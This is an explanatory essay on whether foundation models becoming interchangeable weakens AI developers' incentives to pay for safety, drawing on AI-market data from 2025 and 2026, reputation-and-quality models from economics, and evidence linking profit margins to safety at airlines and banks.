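# Does the commoditization of foundation models weaken developers' incentives to invest in safety?

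## The argument, and the layers between a model and its user

A foundation model is a large AI model that a firm trains once, at high cost, and that many different applications can then use. The most familiar kind is the large language model, which reads and writes text. Many people use these models without dealing with the firm that trained them. For example, a traveller who asks a travel agency's chatbot how to cancel a booking is, as far as the traveller can tell, dealing with the agency. The worry is that if foundation models become interchangeable, and few people know which firm's model a product uses, the firms that train them may lose the profits and reputation that gave them reason to prevent harm.

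### The chain behind a travel chatbot

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a hypothetical market in which several travel agencies compete for the same customers and use a chatbot to serve them more cheaply. If a customer asks about cancellation terms and the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. To reduce this risk, the agency can train the model further on its own private data or pay the model's developer for more safety training.

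Booking.com's AI Trip Planner, which suggests destinations and drafts itineraries, is a real example of such a chain. According to a customer story that OpenAI published, Booking.com connected OpenAI's GPT models to its own data on properties, prices and availability, and launched a first prototype in ten weeks. A companion feature answers questions about particular properties, such as whether there is a crib or whether the pool opens in winter. It runs on OpenAI models fine-tuned (trained further) on property descriptions and on what Booking.com's users have written. If it gives a guest the wrong answer, the fault could lie in the original training, the fine-tuning, or an outdated listing.

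Chip makers, such as NVIDIA, and the cloud companies that rent out data centres full of chips are at the bottom of such a chain. The developer, the firm that trains the model, is above them; for Booking.com that is OpenAI. An inference provider runs the finished model and sells access to it, usually by the token (a fragment of text, the unit in which models read and write). Some buyers go through a router, a marketplace that passes each request on to one of many models and providers. The application firm, here Booking.com or the agency, builds the product and puts its own name on it. The end user is the traveller.

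*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the middle of this chain, where the layers overlap and a model can reach users by several routes. Google both trains models and runs a cloud. Anthropic sells Claude on its own platform and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. More than 20 providers may serve the same open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, subject to its licence. OpenRouter, the leading router, lets an application firm name a fallback model to use in defined circumstances, so the model behind a chatbot could change from one question to the next while the user's screen stays the same.

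No one in the supply chain between a model and its user can see the whole chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that developers know how their models tend to fail but not what customers will do with them. The firms that adapt the models for the settings where harm occurs are often smaller and less technically capable. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), these firms also have a limited view upstream, even though they strongly shape how the public understands the models. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) shows that a firm that must explain its product's predictions cannot probe a supplier's model as it would its own, so it must build its explanation from the supplier's explanations, and the result is less accurate. This limited visibility also makes it harder to work out who caused a failure.

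### Commoditization, cheapness and invisibility

Commoditization is the process by which rival products become interchangeable to buyers, so that price decides the sale and margins (the price of a unit minus the cost of supplying it) shrink. *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously* (Kannegieter, 2025) gives the usual examples of corn and crude oil, where one unit is as good as another and sells for about the same price. *Toward an Understanding of Industry Commoditization* (Reimann, Schilke and Thomas, 2010) describes four changes: products grow more alike, customers grow more sensitive to price, switching suppliers gets easier, and the industry becomes more stable. The AI industry has shown little of this stability so far.

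*Artificial Intelligence markets*, an OECD policy brief, reports that a quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. This does not by itself show commoditization, because prices can also fall when sellers' costs fall. In a hypothetical example, a developer sells a million tokens for $10 and spends $6 to supply them, a margin of $4. Better software cuts the cost to $1, the developer cuts the price to $3, and customers buy three times as much. The margin per million tokens falls to $2, but the developer's total earnings above cost rise from $4 to $6.

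Now suppose rivals offer models that customers cannot tell apart from this one. The sellers undercut each other until the price falls to, say, $1.10. The margin is then ten cents, so the developer would need forty times the original volume to earn the original $4.

Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, draw the same distinction. They argue that cheaper tokens need not hurt developers, because demand may grow enough to make up for the lower price. The danger, which they call the commodity trap, is selling the same product as their rivals. The trap is an example of the Bertrand paradox, in which firms that sell the same product and compete on price push the price down to the cost of supplying one more unit. Demand growth and the commodity trap may be happening at once. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, reports that AI companies have begun competing on cost,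 in a price war that may hurt margins even as it raises demand.

Products also differ in whether the public can see the model behind them. In January 2026, Google (2026) and Apple jointly announced that the next generation of Apple's foundation models would be based on Google's Gemini models and would help power Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Apple had reportedly planned to pay about $1 billion a year, according to Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026), but the companies disclosed no terms. Many iPhone owners may never hear Gemini's name, though Campus Technology's *Apple and Google Strike AI Deal to Bring Gemini Models to Siri* (2026) noted that month that it was still unclear how far Apple would present the technology as its own. By contrast, the Chinese developer DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 because its models were comparatively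 cheap to train, and its app reached first place in the US App Store.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "buyer". The buyer of a model is usually the application firm, which knows what it is paying for. When a travel agency runs a chatbot on a model, the agency is buying the model and the traveller is buying a hotel room. The agency may find the model irreplaceable even though the traveller has never heard of it, or the traveller may know the model well while the agency sees it as one of six that would do. The marketing literature can blur this distinction. *Measuring Product Commoditization*, by Wagner, Sepúlveda Simon and Enke, presents a scale with four dimensions, which are brand importance, ease of switching, price sensitivity and product homogeneity. Including brand importance makes sense for goods that consumers choose themselves, but when a model is inside another firm's chatbot,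 the consumer who could answer questions about brands did not choose the model.

### Safety investment, and whom it protects

Safety investment is spending by a developer or an application firm to make harm from a model less likely or less severe. Tsoy's economic model includes one form of this investment, which is gathering data for extra training, for example to make a chatbot avoid toxic language or refuse to give unqualified advice. In this economic model, the developer's training benefits every application firm that uses the foundation model, while an application firm's own training benefits only that firm.

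The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers a much wider range of safety measures. Developers can remove hazardous material from the training data, train the model to resist "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get round its restrictions), filter its inputs and outputs, and watch for malicious users. Several have also published safety frameworks, under which they test a new model for dangerous capabilities and add security and monitoring if it crosses a threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Some of the work continues for as long as the model is on sale. Anthropic, for instance, says it updates its usage policy and its classifiers (automated systems that flag suspect content) based on how people use its models.

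Who benefits from safety work depends on the kind of harm it prevents. Customer harm falls on the people or firms that buy or use the product, like the traveller who loses a refund and the agency that has to apologise. External harm falls on people who are not party to the sale and, at its most severe, includes catastrophes.

| Safety investment | Effect on customer harm | Effect on external harm |
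|---|---|---|
| Training the model not to give false or unqualified advice | Large: fewer misled travellers, fewer embarrassed agencies | Small |
| Training the model to refuse criminal requests | Small for honest customers | Large: protects the targets of fraud, hacking and weapons |
| Testing before release | Finds errors that would annoy or injure users | Finds dangerous capabilities |
| Monitoring for misuse | Some: catches attacks on an application firm or its users | Large: cuts off offenders whose victims are strangers |
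| Security of the weights (the model's trained parameters) | Small | Large: stops thieves from running the model with no filters or monitoring |

The division matters because customers can respond to harm. A misled traveller can book elsewhere next time, and an agency that loses travellers can press its supplier to improve or switch to another. Someone who loses their savings to a fraudster's well-written email never bought anything from the developer, so they can't respond by taking their business elsewhere.

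Two rows of the table need qualification. Testing before release protects both customers and outsiders under a single budget, so a developer short of money could keep the tests that customers care about and drop the rest without visibly changing the product. Securing the weights mainly protects outsiders, but a developer also has a selfish reason to pay for it, because anyone who steals the weights has a copy of the product. That reason is weaker if a free model does the same job.

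### The argument, link by link

The case that commoditization weakens safety runs as follows.

1. Models become interchangeable, and competition shrinks the developers' margins.
2. Models reach people inside other firms' products, and the developer disappears from the public's view.
3. When something goes wrong, blame lands on the application firm.
4. The developer, with less to spend and less to lose, spends less on safety.

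The invented figures above illustrate how the first link in the argument affects the last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filters need extra computing power. Suppose a filter adds five cents to the cost of supplying a million tokens. A developer with a margin of $4 would lose just over 1% of its profit, but one with a margin of ten cents would lose half, unless customers will pay more for the filter or every rival has to bear the same cost.

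But any step in this argument can fail. Margins may hold up if one developer stays clearly ahead, or if developers start selling applications and services built on their own models, as Narayanan and Kapur expect. People may also know which developer's model a product uses. Google's role in Siri was announced publicly, and OpenAI advertises its work for Booking.com. Reporters and courts may look past the chatbot to the model underneath.

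The fourth link could fail even if the first three held. Tsoy's economic model treats the blame link as an assumption. Only the agencies bear the cost of accidents, because the developer does not fully control how they train and deploy the foundation model, which makes direct responsibility hard to assign. The developer still has a reason to invest in safety, because a safer foundation model saves the agencies money and the developer can bargain for part of the saving in its access fee. The economic model covers lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks, so it applies far more to the misled traveller than to the victim of a fraud or a weapon.

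Kannegieter, a law student at Yale, published a related argument in the online magazine *Tech Policy Press* in March 2025, two months after DeepSeek's models had shaken the stock market. Kannegieter wrote that models had not yet become commodities, but could if open models caught up with closed ones or if rival developers kept matching each other. Developers would then have to cut prices as far as they could, and value would move to the applications above the models and to the hardware and tools below them. The article thus links commoditization to lower margins, but it does not discuss blame or suggest that developers would cut their safety budgets.

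Kannegieter claims instead that the safety work would accomplish less. The policy and product teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and similar firms test their models by attacking them and train them to behave acceptably, but those efforts are "only valuable if users run their models." Once users can get similar performance from models hosted in other jurisdictions, any one firm's restrictions do much less to limit what people do. Voluntary standards also weaken, because more producers have to agree to them.

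This claim is about effectiveness, so it would hold even for a developer with ample profits and the best intentions. It is much stronger for some harms than for others. Suppose ten equally good models are on the market and nine refuse to help with fraud. A fraudster needs only the tenth, so the ninth refusal protects hardly anyone whom the first eight did not. The honest traveller, however, isn't looking for a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, and every agency that switches to a more careful model makes its own customers safer, whatever the other nine models do. Kannegieter's point is therefore mostly about deliberate misuse, much of which is external harm, and even there it depends on the models being equally capable. A developer with a real lead can still withhold its most dangerous capabilities for as long as the lead lasts.

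The two arguments can reinforce each other, because a developer that doubts its safeguards change anything will find them easier to cut when money is short. But safety can still earn or save a developer money. It can protect the developer's reputation, which the OECD lists among the features of the market for foundation models, though reputation is worth protecting only if there are future profits. It can also attract application firms, which have their own names at stake and may pay more for a model with fewer embarrassing failures. Both incentives depend on customers who notice and care, whereas the law can make a developer answer for harm to people who never bought anything, or set a minimum level of safety that every competitor must pay for. However, Tsoy finds that strict minimums also cut profits and could drive a developer out of the market.

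## How interchangeable models are in 2026

The first step in the argument is that interchangeable models leave developers with thin margins. The Bertrand paradox describes when this should happen, and sales data from 2025 and 2026 provide a rough test.

### Why identical products leave no margin

The paradox is named after Joseph Bertrand, a nineteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose two developers sell models that customers cannot tell apart. Each developer spends $1 to supply a million tokens, and customers buy 100 million tokens a day from whichever is cheaper. If both charge $5 per million, they split the sales and each earns 50 × $4 = $200 a day above cost. If one cuts its price to $4.90, it wins every customer and earns 100 × $3.90 = $390. The other would then sell nothing, so it cuts its price to $4.80. Undercutting is profitable at any price noticeably above the marginal cost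 of $1, so the price falls to $1. Economists call this a paradox because it takes only two sellers, while one might expect such thin margins only in a market with hundreds.

At a price of $1, neither developer recovers any of the money it spent training its model or testing it for dangerous capabilities before release. Those costs do not depend on how many customers the model has.

The result depends on strict assumptions. If one developer's cost is 60 cents and the other's is $1, the cheaper one can charge 99 cents and keep the 39-cent difference. If neither has enough chips to serve the whole market, a developer that cuts its price attracts customers it cannot serve, so prices can stay above cost. Customers who find one model slightly better for their work will stay with it after a rival's small price cut.

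Narayanan and Kapur accept that firms usually escape the paradox but argue that selling access to models meets its conditions unusually well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all stayed at the frontier of capability, and their models cluster near the top of hundreds of benchmark tests whose scores any customer can read. Their costs are similar because know-how spreads quickly and each new training method reaches all of them at about the same time. A railway had captive customers along its line, whereas a developer can sell almost anywhere. Railways also colluded at times to keep prices up, which would be hard for developers when cheaper models are nearly as capable. Routing tools remove most of the work of switching between developers' models.

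Narayanan and Kapur are forecasting a mature market. Large training runs still produce better models and computing capacity is arguably scarce, but they expect both conditions to fade. They also doubt that high sales volume could make up for thin margins. Recovering $4 trillion of investment over five years takes $800 billion a year in profit, which at a 5% net margin requires $16 trillion in annual revenue. They note that the research firm SemiAnalysis expects scarce computing power to keep gross margins high, so much of the disagreement is about how long the scarcity will last.

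### What application firms bought in 2025

In a December 2025 working paper, Demirer and colleagues studied what application firms paid for. They collected prices and usage from OpenRouter, which handled more than 100 trillion tokens in 2025, and analysed firm-level usage on Microsoft's Azure cloud from July 2023 to June 2025. Neither source covers the whole market. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately start-ups, and programming makes up nearly half of their recent use. Azure's customers are probably more established, but OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones available there in that period.

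Much of what they found looks like a commodity market. The number of developers with a model on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025, almost entirely because of newcomers with open-weight models. The number selling closed models, whose weights stay private, had remained at ten since April. The price of GPT-4's level of capability, which was OpenAI's best in 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years, from $10 to about a cent for the same work. Customers also switched models quickly. None of the ten most popular models in December 2025 had existed in February, and Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI each held the largest share at some point in the year.

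The thousandfold fall in prices is ambiguous in the same way as the OECD's price index, because costs fell too. Demirer and colleagues repeat the figure in their 2026 article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Passages from the article reproduced in the German newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger* give three causes: newer models need less computation for the same result, better hardware and software make each model cheaper to run, and competition pushes prices down. Firms used the savings to buy better models, so the average price they paid per token hardly changed during 2025.

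Other findings suggest that models are not interchangeable. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores, yet most customers kept paying for closed ones. Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that open models' share of tokens stayed below 30%, but their monthly figures show it rising to 45% in August 2025 before falling to 25% in December. Even 45% is low if customers could get the same product for a tenth of the price. Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss real differences in quality, or that customers may value open models less because of weaker brands, privacy concerns or poorer support.

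Developers of closed models also behaved like firms with some control over their prices. They usually kept a model at its launch price for its whole life. Weighted by usage, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weekly observations, against 10.5% for open ones. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its existing customers upgraded to it. Use of the previous model fell by almost as much as use of the new one rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's leading models barely moved.

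In the Azure records, the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms still sent over 90% of their usage to a single model. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation. The concentration does not prove that firms are loyal to one model, because a firm can move all its usage to another the next month. The rapid turnover on OpenRouter suggests that some do.

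### Market share and price elasticity

A developer's market share does not show whether it can hold its price. Market share measures each seller's portion of sales at today's prices, while price elasticity measures how sales would respond if a price changed. At an elasticity of 2, raising the price by 1% loses about 2% of sales. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road may each have half the local trade, yet either would lose nearly all of it by charging 10% more. A specialist bookshop might have 1% of a city's book sales and lose few customers after the same increase. Under Bertrand competition, the elasticity facing each seller is close to infinite, whatever its share.

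A single open-weight model sold by several hosts is the closest match to Bertrand's identical products. Demirer and colleagues compared such hosts and estimated an elasticity of about 1.1, meaning that a host which raised its price by 10% would lose roughly 11% of its traffic. This is far below the infinite elasticity that Bertrand's model predicts. Prices for the same model also varied widely between hosts, and differences in speed and reliability probably explain only part of the gap. Customers may be even less sensitive to price than the estimate suggests, because OpenRouter's software chooses the host for some requests and takes price into account. The estimate covers only open models, since closed ones cost almost the same everywhere.

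The best available estimate of competition between developers comes from *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a study by a student at New York University. It sorted each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value groups and followed them for 27 weeks, up to February 2026. The estimated price elasticity of demand was about 0.78. That number is hard to take literally, because it implies that a developer could increase revenue by raising its prices, even though it would serve fewer tokens. Perhaps developers were keeping prices low to win customers, or perhaps 27 weeks is too short to catch slower switching. The estimate also depends on how much demand is assumed to exist outside the sample, and assuming a smaller market raises it to 1.10.

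Lisk's other result is more robust. When a product's price rose, sales of rivals of the same type (open or closed) grew about 15 times as much, in percentage terms, as sales of rivals of the other type. This ratio barely changed under different assumptions about market size. At the start of 2026, then, a closed developer had more to fear from another closed developer's price cut than from a cheap open model.

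### The shift toward open models in 2026

That boundary seems to have weakened since. *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (SnipVote, 2026) reports that open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 26.8% to 71.7% within a year. It is an AI-written summary of a post by Hugging Face, which distributes open models and has an interest in their success, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Other counts also suggest a shift to open models. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports a 56% share in August on a similar gateway run by the web-hosting company Vercel. *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that Chinese models handled 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, and that the top two models were both from DeepSeek, which releases its weights.

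None of these platforms represents the whole market. Routers attract customers who want to compare models, and their counts leave out large firms with direct contracts. Lambert (2026), who compiles such figures, calls all existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?*

Token share also overstates the shift in spending. SnipVote puts the average price of open models at a quarter of the closed models' price. If that ratio held for the tokens customers bought, open models' 71.7% of tokens would account for only about 39% of spending. Rough numbers also suggest that closed models' usage grew, although open models took most of the growth. In Lisk's data, OpenRouter's weekly traffic was about 10 trillion tokens in February 2026, and closed models had perhaps three quarters of that. Their 28% share of 210 trillion in November is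 about eight times as many tokens.

Price trends are less encouraging for developers. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) compares a week in early January with one in mid-November. Paid tokens rose 44-fold, spending rose 7.6-fold, and the average price per token fell by 83%. Many customers who had spent their savings on better models in 2025 evidently took the lower price in 2026. In the latest four-week comparison, usage grew by 39% while spending did not grow. If that pattern lasted, lower prices would no longer bring in more money overall, but four weeks are too few to establish a trend.

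Automatic routing makes those savings easier to get, but it can also work against commoditization. If a router sends simple requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, the two aren't being used interchangeably, and the expensive model's developer can keep charging a premium for the hard requests.

### What a leading developer earns

Anthropic's accounts show margins more directly. In October 2026 the company filed a prospectus for its stock-market listing, and in November it added third-quarter results. The table combines figures from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The third-quarter computing costs come from the investor-research firm Sacra, and the first-quarter column is calculated by subtraction.

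| Anthropic in 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Spending on computing power | $3.3 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of computing power | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Sacra points out that the spending covers more than answering customers' requests, so the third row is not a gross margin. Even if all the computing power in the third quarter had gone to customers, Anthropic would have kept about 42 cents of each dollar of revenue to cover everything else, while the sellers in Bertrand's model would have kept nothing. Before the accounts were public, the investor-research firm PitchBook (2026) had estimated a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter.

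Anthropic returned to a loss in the third quarter and attributed its lower margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing power. Such costs are expected when capacity is scarce, so the loss is not a sign of a price war either. If Narayanan and Kapur are right that the scarcity is temporary, that cost should ease, but so should the upward pressure that scarcity puts on prices.

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, but growth then slowed to 46%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a rough patch in the quality of Anthropic's models at a time when OpenAI's Astra had impressed users, though some people blamed a seasonal dip. If Mowshowitz is right, customers at the frontier switch quickly when another model is better. This differs from Bertrand competition, in which customers switch for a lower price.

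Most of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from charging for tokens rather than from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). This could mean that Anthropic depends on the business Narayanan and Kapur expect to become unprofitable. But they point out that a developer can also charge by the token for a finished product, such as Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, so the billing method doesn't show what customers are paying for. OpenAI looks less exposed, since by their account most of its revenue has long come from ChatGPT, which it sells under its own name.

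Investors did not value Anthropic as a seller of commodities. Its shares opened 34% above the offer price in November and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). That price is weak evidence about today's models, because it also reflects hopes for products that do not exist yet.

### Frontier, near-frontier and open-weight models

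Frontier models are not commodities in late 2026. Their developers still have margins that can pay for safety work, and customers choose among the models at least partly on quality. But closed models have only a short lead over open ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September the top four models on a leading benchmark index were closed and the next four were open. The best open model was three points behind the leader at 60% of its price. Mozilla estimates that open models reach a given level about four months after closed ones, and that either kind is adequate for tasks that take less than eight hours. A frontier developer's premium therefore depends on customers with longer or harder tasks, and on replacing its model before others catch up.

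Closed models just behind the frontier are in a much weaker position and are quickly becoming commodities. Many customers never needed the best model. In December 2025, the best model scored above 0.7 on a capability index, but models scoring about 0.6 or less handled 90% of tokens on OpenRouter, and the average for translation tokens was 0.32. A developer that keeps such a model at its launch price, as closed developers have tended to do, now competes with open models that do the same work for a fraction of the price. Familiarity, privacy and support may keep some customers for a while, but the 2026 figures suggest that these advantages are worth less than they were a year earlier.

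Open-weight models are the closest to a true commodity, because anyone with enough chips can sell access to the same model. Hosts charge different prices for the same model, so even this market is not perfectly competitive, but the host keeps any margin. Unless the licence requires a payment, the firm that trained the model earns nothing when another company hosts it. It has to pay for safety work with revenue from its own hosting, income from another line of business, or its investors' money.

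## Why a safety reputation needs a profit margin behind it

Fear of losing its reputation gives a seller a reason to maintain quality only if the loss would cost it money. A developer that sells its AI model at cost makes no profit from its customers, so it would lose no profit if a scandal drove them away. Economists worked this out in the early 1980s for goods such as hamburgers and washing machines. Their models show how large a profit margin a developer would need for safety to be worth the expense, and how much larger the margin would have to be if nobody could trace failures back to the developer.

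### The price that keeps a seller honest

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, consider a market in which buyers can't judge a product until they have bought it and no court will enforce a promise of quality. Buyers can punish a firm that cheats only by going elsewhere. Klein and Leffler make this punishment as severe as possible by assuming that buyers know which firm made each product and all learn at once when a firm cheats. Even so, cheating pays if the price only just covers the cost of good quality, because the firm saves money once and loses only future sales that would have made no profit. Buyers who understand this won't pay for quality they don't expect to get, so the market supplies only the lowest quality, which they can check before buying.

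A higher price solves the problem by giving the firm a stream of profit that it keeps only while it behaves. Klein and Leffler compare the extra payment to "protection money".

A numerical example shows how much is enough. Suppose it costs a developer $6 to supply a million tokens with proper safety work (call this c_H) and $4 without it (c_L). The price is p, and the interest rate, r, is 10% a year. A developer that neglects safety for a year saves c_H − c_L, or $2, on every million tokens. If its customers find out and leave for good, it loses a margin of p − c_H every year from then on. At 10% interest, an income of $1 a year for ever is worth $10 today, because $10 in the bank would pay $1 a year. The lost margins are therefore worth (p − c_H)/r, and safety pays only if that is at least as much as the saving:

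(p − c_H)/r ≥ c_H − c_L, which is the same as p − c_H ≥ r(c_H − c_L)

In the example the developer needs a margin of 20 cents, so the price must be at least $6.20.

*Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) explains why competitors won't necessarily undercut that price. A newcomer has no reputation, so at first it has to sell a good product for the price of a bad one. In the example, it would lose $2 per million tokens in its first year. The later margin of 20 cents a year is exactly a 10% return on that loss, so on average firms earn no excess profit.

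Klein and Leffler give a different reason. In their model, buyers know what quality costs and expect a seller to cheat if its price is too low, so a firm that cut its price to $6.05 would lose customers. Firms compete for the extra profit in other ways, such as by spending it on advertising or an expensive sign.

So competition destroys the margin that supports quality when buyers cannot estimate what safety costs or do not care about safety, but not by itself. An application firm that picks the cheapest model with a good enough benchmark score is unlikely to reject a model because its price leaves the developer too little profit to have a reason to stay careful.

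### When failures are hard to trace

The basic model assumes that cheating always comes to light. A developer that neglects safety may be luckier than that. Perhaps nothing goes wrong that year, or nobody notices, or the application firm takes the blame. Let α stand for the attribution probability, the chance per period that neglect causes a failure that people notice and trace to the developer. Neglect now puts the future margins at risk only with probability α, and the condition becomes:

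p − c_H ≥ r(c_H − c_L)/α

This extends the basic model. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a draft of the 1983 article, derives an equivalent formula by assuming that buyers miss a product's true quality with some probability. The draft gives safety features as an example of a quality buyers may struggle to judge even after buying the product.

| Attribution probability (α) | Margin needed per million tokens | Lowest price that supports safety |
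|---|---|---|
| 1 (every case of neglect comes to light) | $0.20 | $6.20 |
| 0.2 (one in five) | $1.00 | $7.00 |
| 0.05 (one in twenty) | $4.00 | $10.00 |

The figures stay the same if the developer plans to neglect safety every year until someone catches it, because the gamble is the same each year. A legal minimum standard would lower them. If the standard forced even a careless developer to spend $5 per million tokens, neglect would save only $1 and every margin in the table would halve.

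Thin margins and hidden models each weaken a developer's incentive to invest in safety, and the two effects compound. Suppose a developer has a margin of $4 and an attribution probability of 0.2. Its future margins are worth $40, so neglecting safety costs it 0.2 × $40 = $8 on average and saves only $2. If competition cuts the margin to $1, the expected loss falls to $2, which is just enough to keep the developer careful. The expected loss is also $2 if the margin stays at $4 but the model is hidden inside other firms' products, so that the attribution probability falls to 0.05. If both happen, the expected loss is only 50 cents, and neglect saves more than it costs. If the margin falls to ten cents, the future margins are worth only $1, so even certain exposure would not deter a developer from saving $2.

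The margin must also be larger when buyers are slow to discover neglect. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, shows that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards good quality only after a lag. In the formula from the 1980 draft, the margin needed rises from 20 cents to $1.22 if buyers always discover neglect but take five years to do so.

Careful developers also have failures, which the basic model leaves out. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, studies buyers who can judge quality only imperfectly even after using the product. Good firms still end up with more customers, because fewer of their customers leave dissatisfied. However, the reward for being careful shrinks, because a careful developer expects to keep its reputation for less time and its care does less to protect it. Suppose a careful developer has a 5% chance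 each year of a failure that drives away all its customers, and a careless one has a 20% chance. The margin needed is then $2, twice the figure in the table for α = 0.2.

### What a developer has to lose

The example treats safety as a cost of every token, which suits a filter that runs on each request. Testing before release is a fixed cost, so the incentive to pay for it depends on the developer's total profit. A testing programme that costs $200 million a year needs a yearly profit of at least $100 million if α is 0.2, or $400 million if α is 0.05. A developer that earns a tenth of its old margin on ten times the volume has as much reason as before to pay for the tests, but less reason to pay for the filter. Falling prices in a growing market therefore weaken the incentive to run safeguards on every request more than they weaken the incentive to test.

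Expected future profits also give a developer a reason to protect its reputation. Klein and Leffler point out that a firm with growing demand needs a smaller premium, because it has more future sales to lose. Anthropic's peak value of $2 trillion, for example, rested largely on profits it has not made yet. If neglecting safety saved Anthropic $1 billion a year (an invented figure), a 1-in-2,000 chance each year of destroying the company would offset the saving. For a scandal that wiped out only 1% of its value, the chance would have to be 1 in 20. This incentive is strong, but it would weaken as soon as investors expected commodity margins, even if current margins had not changed.

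A firm has little reason to protect its reputation if it has no future sales to lose. Klein and Leffler show that if everyone knows when a firm will close, no price premium is large enough to keep it honest, because it will cheat in its last period. Buyers expect this and won't pay the premium then, so the firm has no reason to stay honest in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. A premium can still work if buyers know only that the firm will close some day. A developer that is running out of money, or expects a rival's next model to take its customers, is closer to the first case than a developer with a secure lead is.

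Money that a firm has spent and cannot recover can partly replace a price premium as a reason to protect its reputation. Klein and Leffler measure the margin against the costs a firm could recover by closing down. A developer could rent out its chips, but it could not get back the money it spent on a training run. If its price includes a return on that run, it would lose the return when its customers left. Rogerson likewise finds that higher fixed costs can lead to higher quality. High training costs might therefore make developers more careful, as long as prices are high enough to repay some of those costs, which they aren't under Bertrand competition.

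A developer may also have profits in other markets to protect. Rasmusen (2012) extends Klein and Leffler's model to firms with several products and finds that a firm can use its reputation in one market to guarantee quality in another, but only if it has a monopoly on at least one product. On this account, a company that dominates another market could sell a safe model at a thin margin if customers knew it had made the model.

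### Evidence from airlines and banks

Airlines are a useful test because passengers can't inspect an airline's maintenance before they board. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the annual accidents of 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins the year before. It controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and anything that affected all airlines in a given year. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation in the sample) was associated with about 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

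The effect was modest and imprecisely estimated. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. That makes it harder to argue that some airlines simply had managers who were better at both profit and safety.

The link between margins and accidents came mainly from the smaller airlines in the sample, and Rose found no clear link among the largest. In data on less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986, a small airline's reported incidents fell by 4% to 8% when its margin rose by one percentage point, while the largest airlines reported slightly more incidents when they were more profitable. Rose suggests that regulators may watch the largest airlines more closely, which would leave them less freedom to cut back on safety.

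Rose's data cannot show why profits and safety moved together. Airlines may have been protecting their reputations. But an airline short of cash might also put off maintenance it would like to do, and one close to bankruptcy might gamble because its creditors would bear much of the loss. The difference matters for AI developers because investors can relieve a shortage of cash, but their money does not give a developer a reason to protect a reputation that will never earn a profit.

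Later airline studies have had mixed results. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, used a longer run of data from after the industry's deregulation in 1978 and again found that accident rates were higher when profits were lower. A Brigham Young University news release describes a study by Peter Madsen, a management professor there, of 915 accidents at 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. Accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target, and the chance of an accident was 7% lower for every 10% by which the airline missed or beat that target. Madsen attributes this to people taking risks, sometimes without realising it, when a goal is within reach.

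If Madsen is right, an airline becomes safer when its profits collapse, which is hard to reconcile with Rose. Madsen's finding does not directly contradict the margin condition, which concerns the profits a firm expects over many years, not how far it is from this year's target. But the studies together give only moderate support to the claim that thin margins make firms careless, and the support is weakest for the largest firms.

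Banking offers a test in which customers had little reason to punish risk, because the US government insured their deposits. It charged every bank the same rate for this insurance, however risky the bank's loans were. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, asked why this system worked well for most of its first fifty years and ran into serious trouble only in the early 1980s. Keeley argued that a bank's charter (its licence to operate) had been valuable while competition was limited, and a bank that failed would lose it. As competition grew, charters lost value and banks had less reason to be careful.

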